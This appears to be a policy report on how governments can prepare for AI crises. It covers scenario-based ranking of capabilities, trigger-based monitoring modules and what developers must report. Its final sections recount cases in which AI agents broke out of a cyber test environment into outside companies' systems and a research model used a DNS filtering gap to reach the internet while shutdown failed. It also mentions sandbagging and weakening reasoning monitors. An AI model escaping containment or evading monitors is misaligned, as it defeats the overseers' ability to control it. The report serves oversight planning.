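| Load-bearing | N ∧ E ≥ 2 | Capabilities that help and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | N ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ S = 3 | The same, but only in the most severe scenarios |

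The name "no-regret" overstates what the rule shows, because the rule does not compare a capability with other uses of the same money, as the regret table does. Purely financial costs get the lowest externality score, so a capability that costs billions can do as well as one that costs almost nothing. Every scenario is a crisis, and the raters judge each capability at the moment a government would use it, so they never score the cost of maintaining a capability for 20 years and not needing it.

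### What the pilot found

The team has tried the method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice, and says the resulting ranking is tentative. Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could begin before it has settled its attitude to risk. They propose two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking the working relationships with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators that a response would need.

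The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five rules count any capability that is at least partly effective. The decisive-only rule counts only decisive capabilities, and it produced a different order. Containing deployed AI systems met that rule in nine of the 28 scenarios (32%), while mobilising institutions met it in one (4%). Mobilising institutions therefore seems to help a little in almost every scenario, and containment seems to decide the outcome in a minority of them. A government still has to choose whether it values broad but modest help more than occasional decisive help.

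Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Spending on these capabilities may therefore achieve very little until nearly all of them are in place. As with the ten-step tasks, 12 capabilities that each had an independent 90% chance of working would all work only 28% of the time. A ranking that counts capabilities one by one doesn't account for this, so a ministry could buy the top two and still be unable to stop an AI system that had escaped human control. Biological scenarios needed few of the 13, so a partial set would be worth more in those cases.

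One scenario, about a race to build AGI, needed none of the preparations on the team's list. The team thinks either that the list has a gap or that emergency response is the wrong way to address that problem.

The ratings also suggest where preparation matters most. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of the pairings involved a capability that a government would need but could not use without preparing in advance. The figure was 57% for concentrations of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. This pattern is plausible, because health agencies and cyber-defence teams already exist. But the raters were guessing at what a "generic" competent government could do, and real governments differ. For instance, a government can cut off computing power more easily if the computers are in its own country.

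### When the scenario set is skewed

The result of a rule that counts scenarios depends on which scenarios are in the set. The best-documented example is in *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress. To work out what police, firefighters and medical crews across the country should be able to do, the Department of Homeland Security started from 15 scenarios written by a White House council. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it excluded events for which it thought responders already had well-tested plans.

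The department listed more than 1,600 tasks, picked out about 300 critical ones and grouped them into 36 capabilities. It did not rank the capabilities by the number of these scenarios in which each would be useful. Under that method, a capability useful only against terrorist attacks could score up to 12, while one useful only in natural disasters could score up to 3.

The resulting list was less skewed toward terrorism than the scenarios were. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful in any kind of emergency, and the department estimated that about 80% of the tasks would be needed whatever the scenario. A rescue team, for example, searches a collapsed building in much the same way after a bomb as after an earthquake. The skew was clearest in prevention, where all five capabilities concerned only terrorism. The department also linked protecting vital infrastructure only to terrorist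 attacks, although that capability included work, such as changing building codes, that would also reduce flood damage.

Spending was more lopsided, with almost three of every four dollars that Congress provided for first-responder grants in 2005 going to programmes focused on terrorism. GAO interviewed 69 emergency departments, and 37 wanted more freedom to prepare for events that were more likely in their area. But Congress and the president had already ordered an emphasis on terrorism, so the money would probably have gone there anyway. The case suggests that response skills carry over well from one danger to another, and that a skewed set of scenarios does the most harm to work aimed at preventing a particular danger.

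Something similar could happen with AI. The Mengesha team samples its four classes evenly, so each makes up about a quarter of the total, although nobody has shown that they matter equally. If eight more cyberattack scenarios were added to the full set of 32, a capability useful only in cyber scenarios, and in all of them, would go from being useful in 25% of the set to 40%, even without new evidence that cyberattacks had become more dangerous. Minimax regret avoids this problem because repeating a scenario does not change the largest regret, but a single extreme scenario can decide the result. Planners can check for both problems by removing one class or one scenario at a time and seeing whether the ranking changes.

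The larger skew is towards crises. Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their scenarios could occur in at least two of the British government's five futures for 2030. They conclude that the resulting preparations are "no-regret" under the government's own view of the future. But a scenario that fits two futures may be impossible in the other three, and the fit with Slow Burn, the future with the slowest progress, was only 14%.

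### The costs of preparing too much or too little

Many people argue that governments should prepare for fast AI progress because preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously. A government that prepares too late may face dangerous AI systems with no safeguards, failures in critical services and hurried, inconsistent rules. If it prepares 20 years too soon, it still has trained staff and better tests.

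They also caution that preparing for a speculative danger takes money and skilled people away from present problems. Rules that are expensive to follow favour large companies over start-ups, and restrictions on openly available models can concentrate power in a few developers. Badly designed limits can also block defensive uses of AI, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

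The argument from unequal costs can also justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough. Under this argument, each precaution is compared with doing nothing, but a ministry with a fixed budget has to compare it with the other precautions it could fund.

Sarma and colleagues separate preparations that are useful in many futures from those that make sense only if progress is fast or slow. They put technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination in the first group. Aggressive near-term safety requirements belong in the second group because they are justified only if dangerous systems will arrive soon. Waiting to see how AI affects jobs also belongs there, since it works only if governments will have years to react.

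The preparations in the first group are better described as "low-regret" than as worthwhile in every future. Naming the official who would lead a response comes close to being worthwhile in all of them, because it costs little and is useful even in an ordinary cyberattack. Testing staff are also useful if progress is slow, since governments will still buy and regulate AI systems. But they cost money every year, and in a slow future a small team is much easier to justify than a large one. In the regret table, testing capacity scores one point more regret than waiting if progress is slow.

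The claim is also weak under the shortest credible timelines, where Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time. This is the case in which the cost of testing capacity rises from 5 to 9 and strict limits become the better choice. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to start at once and to favour steps they can complete quickly.

Powers to contain an AI system are the hardest preparations to place on the list. The pilot suggests that they could be decisive and are most needed in the most severe scenarios, but a power to shut down commercial computers could deter investment or tempt a government to misuse it even if no crisis came. A government can reduce these risks by preparing the power without using it. It can write the law, decide which court or minister must approve a shutdown, and rehearse with the companies that run the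 computers.

The resulting list has different starting dates for different items:

| Preparation | If progress is slow | If progress is very fast | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institution for each type of crisis | Costs little | Useful almost at once | Now |
| Testing staff and access to models | Useful, but a large team may be wasteful | May not be ready in time | Now, with room to expand |
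| Legal and technical means of containment | Mostly idle, with some risk of misuse | Possibly decisive, if the other parts of the response exist | Draft and rehearse now, use only in a crisis |
| Strict limits on developers | Expensive, and favours large companies | Valuable if already in force | Draft now, impose when a trigger is reached |
| Support for displaced workers | Can wait for evidence of job losses | Too slow if built after the losses begin | Design now, expand as losses appear |

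## How is a modular monitoring protocol designed?

A government that drafts limits on AI developers now to impose later needs a dependable way to know when to act. It cannot rely on one benchmark for long, because leading models soon score near the maximum, and a law that names the benchmark then stops working. A modular protocol avoids this by dividing monitoring into modules that officials can replace individually without redesigning the rest.

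### The eight fields of a module

A module links a question to a measurement, and the measurement to a duty to act. The example below is invented.

| Field | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What officials need to know | Can an AI system finish a month of skilled software work without help? |
| Indicator | What testers measure | Time horizon at 50% success |
| Data source | Who supplies the readings | A government testing institute, every three months |
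| Trigger | Which reading requires action | 34 hours, for a threshold of 160 hours |
| Confidence rule | How sure testers must be | The trigger counts as reached unless testers can rule it out |
| Owner | Who must act | The head of the national cyber agency |
| Required action | What the owner must do | Start a six-month programme to protect hospitals and power companies |
| Expiry date | When the indicator lapses | After 12 months, or sooner if the best model solves most of the longest tasks |

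A module's question and required action record what the government has committed to do. Changing either is a political decision, so it should need approval from whoever set up the module. The indicator and data source only help answer the question, so technical staff can change them as tests improve.

The owner should be a post with the legal power and the budget to act. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to decide who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a model crosses any threshold. An agency that first has to ask parliament for a new power will need much more time to act than its plan assumes.

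The confidence rule prevents arguments about a reading when people should be acting on it. For example, such a rule would have settled whether Anthropic's private August estimate of a speed-up just below 2x counted as 2x.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, contains a cautious rule of this kind. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of one round of capability elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. But OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", so an outsider cannot tell in advance what it would decide from a given set of results.

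The expiry date matters because an old reading looks the same as a current one. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German online guide for European decision-makers, has a card for each signal the institute follows, with the signal's purpose, its current reading, the institute's confidence in that reading and the sources. Experts last reviewed the cards on 6 August 2026. One card still put the doubling time of time horizons at about seven months, although earlier that year METR had published an estimate of 131 days. If each reading had lapsed after six months, someone would have had to look up the newer figure.

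### Four frameworks behind the template

The eight-field template is a synthesis of four existing approaches. None of them has every field, and the combination is untested.

| Field | RAND's indicator table | Six-layer public-sector framework | Dynamic safety cases | Adaptive pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes | By type of risk | Yes, as a claim to defend | Yes, as a decision or assumption |
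| Indicator | Yes | In general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Data source | In places | In general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger | No | Required, but without values | Limits declared in advance | Yes |
| Confidence rule | No | No | Yes, statistical | Reliability is a criterion |
| Owner | No | Yes, by role | Approval records | Names who collects the data |
| Required action | No | Yes | Revalidate or roll back | Yes, the next step in the plan |
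| Expiry date | No | Regular reviews | New evidence after each update | For actions, not indicators |

The RAND table, by Sarma and colleagues, covers five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. For each, it gives the current status, an indicator to follow, and the disagreement among forecasters that progress would help settle. For example, the share of AI research done by AI systems bears on whether AI progress could become self-reinforcing. Tying indicators to disagreements is a good way to choose what to monitor, because it avoids collecting data that would not change anyone's mind.

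RAND deliberately left out triggers because its researchers doubt that officials can specify the right response in advance. Status entries in the table can also go out of date quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues rated leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. Before the end of November, OpenAI's models had scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

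*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) ties monitoring results to actions more readily. Its framework for ministries, courts and other public bodies that use AI has six layers. An institution monitors what AI can do, sorts its own uses of AI by risk, and writes if-then controls that take effect automatically, such as independent review or suspension. It also combines several safeguards, redesigns the work around the AI system, and reviews all of these measures every three or six months.

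Xavier mainly adds organisational planning to the template. Each important project needs a plan that sets out who is accountable, who can override the system and what training staff need. But Xavier gives no trigger values and acknowledges that the framework has not been tested empirically. The review cycle may also be too slow. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about 2.6-fold between half-yearly reviews and 1.6-fold between quarterly ones.

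A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers later proposed updating the safety case with evidence from the system in use, and *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* illustrated this with an example from aviation. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, used the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. They attached safety indicators to the parts of the argument that depend on them, so that a bad reading changes the estimate of risk.

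*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to models that change every few weeks. After each update, the developer has to show again that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence that includes a comparison with the previous version and indicators that stay within limits declared beforehand. Each part of the safety case is a module that the developer can update separately, as long as its link to the overall claim stays clear. The paper's worked example, an AI system that scores bids for government contracts, tests a different part of the method, so it is not evidence that the updating works.

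Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the developer. When evidence expires, the claim of safety loses its support, and the developer has to produce more. In ordinary monitoring, a missing reading triggers no action. A module can adopt the stricter rule by treating the trigger as reached if its indicator expires and nobody has replaced it.

The fourth approach comes from Dutch water management, where planners need to know how long each measure will remain adequate. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) gives each action a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date comes sooner in some scenarios than in others. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with stations where they can change from one line to another. This shows them which choices would close off later ones. A government could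 draw a similar map for AI, showing a move from voluntary testing to compulsory testing and then to limits on release.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Netherlands chose what to monitor for its Delta Programme, the national plan for floods and fresh water. The programme appointed ten experts to a Signal Group, which recorded why each signpost mattered and who would collect the data. The group looked for measurements that would give reliable warning in time and that the responsible authorities would find convincing.

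These aims can conflict. The global average sea level gives an earlier and clearer signal than flood damage because fewer other things affect it, but flood damage is more likely to persuade a minister, so the Dutch experts used both. They counted alarms at the storm barriers as well as closures, because alarms are more frequent and so reveal a change sooner. Similarly, giving an AI model partial credit on a simulated break-in shows improvement before the model can complete the whole task.

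The Dutch method is easier to trust for rivers than for AI. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues tried the method on a simplified version of the Rhine delta, and they note that planners cannot prove in the short term that a planning method works. Water planners also have decades to notice a badly chosen signpost.

### Replacing a saturated benchmark

Consider a hypothetical module whose indicator is the score on a hacking test and whose trigger is a score of 80%. When the best models get close to the maximum score, testers choose a harder test and run both tests on the same models.

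| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 18% |
| B | 74% | 29% |
| C | 83% | 41% |
| D | 91% | 58% |

A score of 80% on the old test lies two-thirds of the way from model B's score to model C's. The same point on the new test is about 37%, which becomes the new trigger. The question and the action the owner must take stay the same.

The overlap between the old and new tests has to begin before the old one becomes too easy. If every available model scores 98% on the old test, testers can no longer tell which score on the new test corresponds to 80% on the old one. They can partly make up for a late start by running older models on the new test, but developers withdraw old models from sale. Models that anyone can download are useful here because they remain available.

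While the old and new tests are both in use, reaching the trigger on either one should require action. Otherwise, officials who dislike the old test's result could switch to the new one and wait. This rule causes some extra false alarms for a few months.

The overlap can end when models from several developers have taken both tests and there are scores on each side of the trigger. Several developers are needed because one company's training may favour one of the tests. The two tests should also rank the models in roughly the same order. A test that ranks them very differently measures a different ability and belongs in a new module. For example, GPT-6 Astra did so much better on ARC-AGI-3 than on freelance projects that neither test could replace the other.

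For some indicators, converting the trigger would be a mistake. A time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, so 160 hours should mean the same on any set of tasks. If a new set gives every model a 25% longer horizon because its task times are more accurate, the old readings were too low. Officials should keep the trigger and correct the past readings, because raising the trigger by 25% would carry the old error into the new module.

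### How far below the threshold should the trigger be?

A trigger set one lead time below the threshold gives enough warning only if testers measure capability continuously. In practice, they test at intervals, so in the worst case a model passes the trigger the day after a test and nobody finds out until the next one.

Let D be the doubling time, T the interval between tests and L the lead time. The response is then ready, at the latest, T + L after the model passes the trigger. In that time, capability doubles (T + L)/D times. For the response to be ready before the threshold, the trigger must satisfy:

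trigger × 2^((T+L)/D) = threshold

Rearranging gives:

trigger = threshold × 2^(−(T+L)/D)

In the invented module, the threshold is 160 hours, T is three months and L is six months. If D is four months, capability doubles 2.25 times in those nine months, so the trigger is about 34 hours. If D is two months, capability doubles 4.5 times, so the trigger is about 7 hours.

| Doubling time | Test every 3 months, 6-month lead time | Test every month, 6-month lead time | Test every 3 months, 3-month lead time |
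|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 73 hours | 87 hours | 95 hours |
| 4 months | 34 hours | 48 hours | 57 hours |
| 2 months | 7 hours | 14 hours | 20 hours |

Shortening the test interval by a month helps exactly as much as shortening the response by a month. But more frequent testing can save at most three months here, while a government that drafts its orders and signs its contracts in advance might save more.

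The doubling time matters most, and officials have the least control over it. Suppose they assume four months and set the trigger at 34 hours, but the true figure is two months. Models would then reach the threshold four and a half months after one first passes the trigger. In the worst case, officials would learn that the trigger has been passed with six weeks left to carry out a six-month programme. The estimated doubling time also depends on the test. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate fell from 165 days to 131, which would lower the trigger from about 51 hours to 38.

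The formula also assumes steady growth, which a protocol for capability jumps cannot rely on. To prepare for a jump that multiplies the horizon by k, planners must also divide the trigger by k. Allowing for a fourfold jump lowers the trigger from 34 hours to about 8.

Uncertainty in a measurement can also make it unclear whether a trigger has been reached. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but the interval extended to 55 hours. With a trigger of 34 hours, an official who used the 16-hour figure would have waited, while one who followed OpenAI's rule would have acted because nobody could rule out 34 hours. A module with that trigger would have needed longer tasks than METR's to give a clear answer. With a trigger of 7 hours, both officials would have acted.

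Each allowance for error is reasonable, but together they can push the trigger below what current models can already do, so that the alarm is always on and gives no information. If the formula produces such a value, the government is already late. It should begin the response at once and look for ways to shorten the lead time, because raising the trigger would not give it more time.

### False alarms

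An early trigger will sometimes fire when no danger is close. How often a firing is correct depends on the quality of the indicator and on the base rate, meaning how often the danger is real at the time of a test.

Suppose the danger is real in 5% of test rounds, and an indicator detects it in 90% of those rounds but gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 rounds, the indicator would fire in 45 of the 50 rounds with real danger and in 95 of the 950 without it. About 32% of its 140 alarms would be correct.

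A second indicator with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both indicators fire in about 40 of the 50 dangerous rounds (0.9 × 0.9 × 50) and about 10 of the 950 safe ones (0.1 × 0.1 × 950), so when both fire, the round is dangerous about 81% of the time.

| Rule for acting | Real dangers caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Share of alarms that are right |
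|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator fires | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Both of two independent indicators fire | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Either of two independent indicators fires | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |
| Both fire, with a correlation of 0.5 | 42.75 | 52.25 | 45% |

Officials who wait for both indicators miss nearly 10 of the 50 real dangers, about twice as many as with one indicator. The gain in accuracy also shrinks quickly if the indicators tend to make the same mistakes. If their correlation is 0.5 in both dangerous and safe rounds, a double alarm is right only 45% of the time, and if they always agree, it is right no more often than a single alarm.

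AI indicators are rarely independent. If two benchmarks contain the kind of coding problem that developers train on heavily, scores on both can rise without a matching gain in real work. Weak elicitation can cause both tests to miss the same ability, and a model that deliberately underperforms on one may do so on the other. Sometimes the same company has influence over several of the measurements. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, and that the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's results.

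Indicators work better in combination when they depend on different people and different evidence. A government could combine a testing institute's results with incident-response companies' reports of real attacks. Those reports have errors of their own, but not ones caused by a flawed benchmark. They also arrive later, since somebody has to misuse the model first. Lee and colleagues advise developers to declare in advance how they will combine several thresholds and to analyse how the measurements correlate. Officials should do the same, although they will have few past alarms from which to estimate the correlation.

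An alarm that is wrong two times in three may still be worth acting on if the first response is cheap. The owner can order a second test after one alarm and start the expensive programme only if that test confirms the alarm. For example, the Dutch Signal Group's early warning about faster sea-level rise led to more research before any new construction. But the second test adds to the lead time. If it takes a month, the trigger in the four-month case has to fall from 34 hours to 28.

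The base rate also changes. If the danger were real in 20% of rounds, 69% of the single indicator's alarms would be correct, and officials who had learned to ignore alarms in a quiet period would be ignoring much more reliable ones.

### Who can see the data?

A module's quality depends on its data source, and developers own most of the best data. Several laws and agreements now oblige them to share some of it. Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

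| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Two weeks after the developer knows |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's risks and safeguards, to the European Commission's AI Office | By release, with a short extension in some cases |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
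| California's SB 53 | A public report on each new model | By release |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, to the state's emergency office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

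Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they are better for checking a module than for giving warning. The European notice about compute can arrive before a developer has finished training, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do. California's summaries of internal risk come closest to what a module needs, since they cover models that the public cannot yet use. A quarterly schedule would also match the three-month test interval in the worked example. But the emergency office receives the developer's summary of its own assessment and may not receive the test results.

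Reports from different companies are hard to combine. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. OpenAI sorts cyber risk into three tiers, the highest for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Another developer may define its tiers differently, so an official cannot put both companies' tiers on one chart. Some risks have no settled tiers. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

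Government testing institutes can solve this problem by running the same tests on every company's models. AISI does so in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar role in the United States. They depend largely on agreements with developers, who decide which models to share and for how long. Sarma and colleagues argue that tests for security risks must happen before release, which requires trusted access and enough technical staff to use it.

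Auditors are the newest source of information. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard.

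A testing institute can measure a model, but it may not know whether the developer has a stronger one. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company tested every model it was using and reported the results accurately. Whether this helps a government depends on what the auditors may tell it. If they report only to the company's board, their findings cannot serve as a module's data source.

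### What stays hidden before release

Even with all these channels, officials may not know that a developer is already using a much stronger model internally. OpenAI's framework covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. It could therefore miss an internal model that greatly speeds up research or would be dangerous if stolen. California's summaries may cover some of these risks, but the developer decides how much detail to include.

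Officials also know little about how much more a company's own staff can get out of a model with better tools, or how fast the company's training methods are improving. The pace of improvement in training methods is the earliest sign that AI research is speeding itself up. Sarma and colleagues think developers are best placed to track it, but each has reason to keep the figures private, because they could help rivals or attract regulators. The researchers suggest that companies agree on a common format now, so they can share the data quickly if governments and developers later decide to coordinate. METR's study of Anthropic shows that an outsider can examine such data, but also that the company can remove much of it before publication.

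Some developers may report nothing. The Code of Practice binds only companies that sign it, and a foreign developer that uses a model only internally may have no duties under any of these rules. For such companies, officials have to rely on estimates of computing power, intelligence reports and any models the companies eventually release.

Planners can include this blindness in the safety margin. If outsiders usually first test a model V months after the developer could have tested it, the formula becomes:

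trigger = threshold × 2^(−(T+V+L)/D)

A three-month delay lowers the trigger in the worked example from 34 hours to 20 if capability doubles every four months, and from 7 hours to 2.5 if it doubles every two months. Requiring developers to give testers access when they first use a model internally, rather than at release, would remove most of that delay.

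## What happened when real thresholds were reached?

Governments have little experience of acting on AI triggers, but two developers have had to act on their own triggers. In four public cases between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI decided that an AI it had developed needed unusual precautions because of what the AI could do or might soon do. Each time, the company itself chose the measurement, judged the result and decided on the response.

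### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In spring 2025, a model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A rule from October 2024, recorded in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), required the company to make the case that each model was still well short of this threshold, rather than to prove that a model had reached it.

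Anthropic could not make that case for Claude Opus 4. The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had judged that a ratio below 1.8 would mean little extra risk and one above 2.8 would mean significant risk, so the result was inconclusive. The ratio for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 was about 1.7, and Anthropic kept the lower level of safeguards for that model.

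Anthropic's chief executive makes such decisions with its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. On 22 May 2025, the company released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Automatic filters blocked help with such weapons, and new security controls made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

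The safeguards were ready on the day of release because Anthropic had started early. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had outlined its plans for them seven months before. But on 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the security standard so that protection against sophisticated insiders was no longer required. The earlier version had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had recruited or compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. This argument is reasonable, although a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters. Because the change came so close to the release, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic set the standard to match the danger or the controls it had ready.

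Outsiders could read the test results and, because the model was on sale, try to get past the filters, but they could not inspect the security controls.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

A year later, Anthropic had no written threshold for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, though this was the ability that alarmed it most. Its policy, which it had rewritten in February 2026, covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

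In internal tests, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic's leaders therefore had to rely on their own judgement. On 2 April, days before the announcement, they had clarified in the policy that the company could pause development or take similar steps even when the policy did not require it. They kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft use the model to find and fix flaws. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access too.

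Governments had no comparable plan ready. By the time Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on 7 April, Anthropic had decided who could use the model.

Restricting access took effect at once, but repairs take longer because software makers have to write each fix and their customers have to install it. Anthropic was in effect giving defenders lead time after the ability had arrived, and how much they got depended partly on its competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also well above AISI's earlier trend, so one company's restraint may not have given them long.

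Outside checks were fairly good in this case. AISI and METR both tested the model, and each flaw that a software maker repaired and disclosed became public evidence of what the model could do. But people without access had to trust Anthropic's figure for the total number of flaws.

### OpenAI's Critical cyber level, August 2026

OpenAI did have a written threshold for cyberattacks. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model with High capability. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Critical cyber level covers models that can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, and models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

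OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On the night of 6 August, after several days of testing a forthcoming model called Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted without waiting for proof.

Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because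 of cyber concerns.

Further tests removed the doubt. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

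OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement. It judged the safeguards good enough for release and began offering the model within days, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model itself, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters. To catch unauthorised actions by the model, OpenAI extended its use of monitors that read Astra's written reasoning. But Astra's system card reported a substantial decline in how well such monitoring works, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

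AISI could test Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. Most outsiders could try only the restricted version, so they could not repeat the tests behind the rating.

### OpenAI's containment failures, July and September 2026

Within a few weeks, OpenAI had both a capability warning, which is a finding about what a model can do, and a containment incident, in which a model gets outside the limits its developer set. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains them together, but they had different causes and called for different responses.

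Fortune (2026) reported that in July, AI agents taking a cyber test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. An unreleased research prototype was mainly responsible, and Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, early signals could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so waiting for that threshold would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented it, but it had not applied them to this test.

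The first pause was a response to this incident. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring. Smaller runs then resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The extra restrictions on Astra were a response to the capability warning.

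Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all the training runs and tests in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all such work with models at least as capable as Sol. If a monitor detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm and were expected to pause the work if they could not.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) likened this to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster. That probably overstates the computing power needed, because a cluster also does work other than running the monitored models.

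The new arrangements failed on 20 September. A research model was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet when it found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. It used the gap to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

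OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet and the monitors detected it, but detection was of little use without a reliable way to stop the run.

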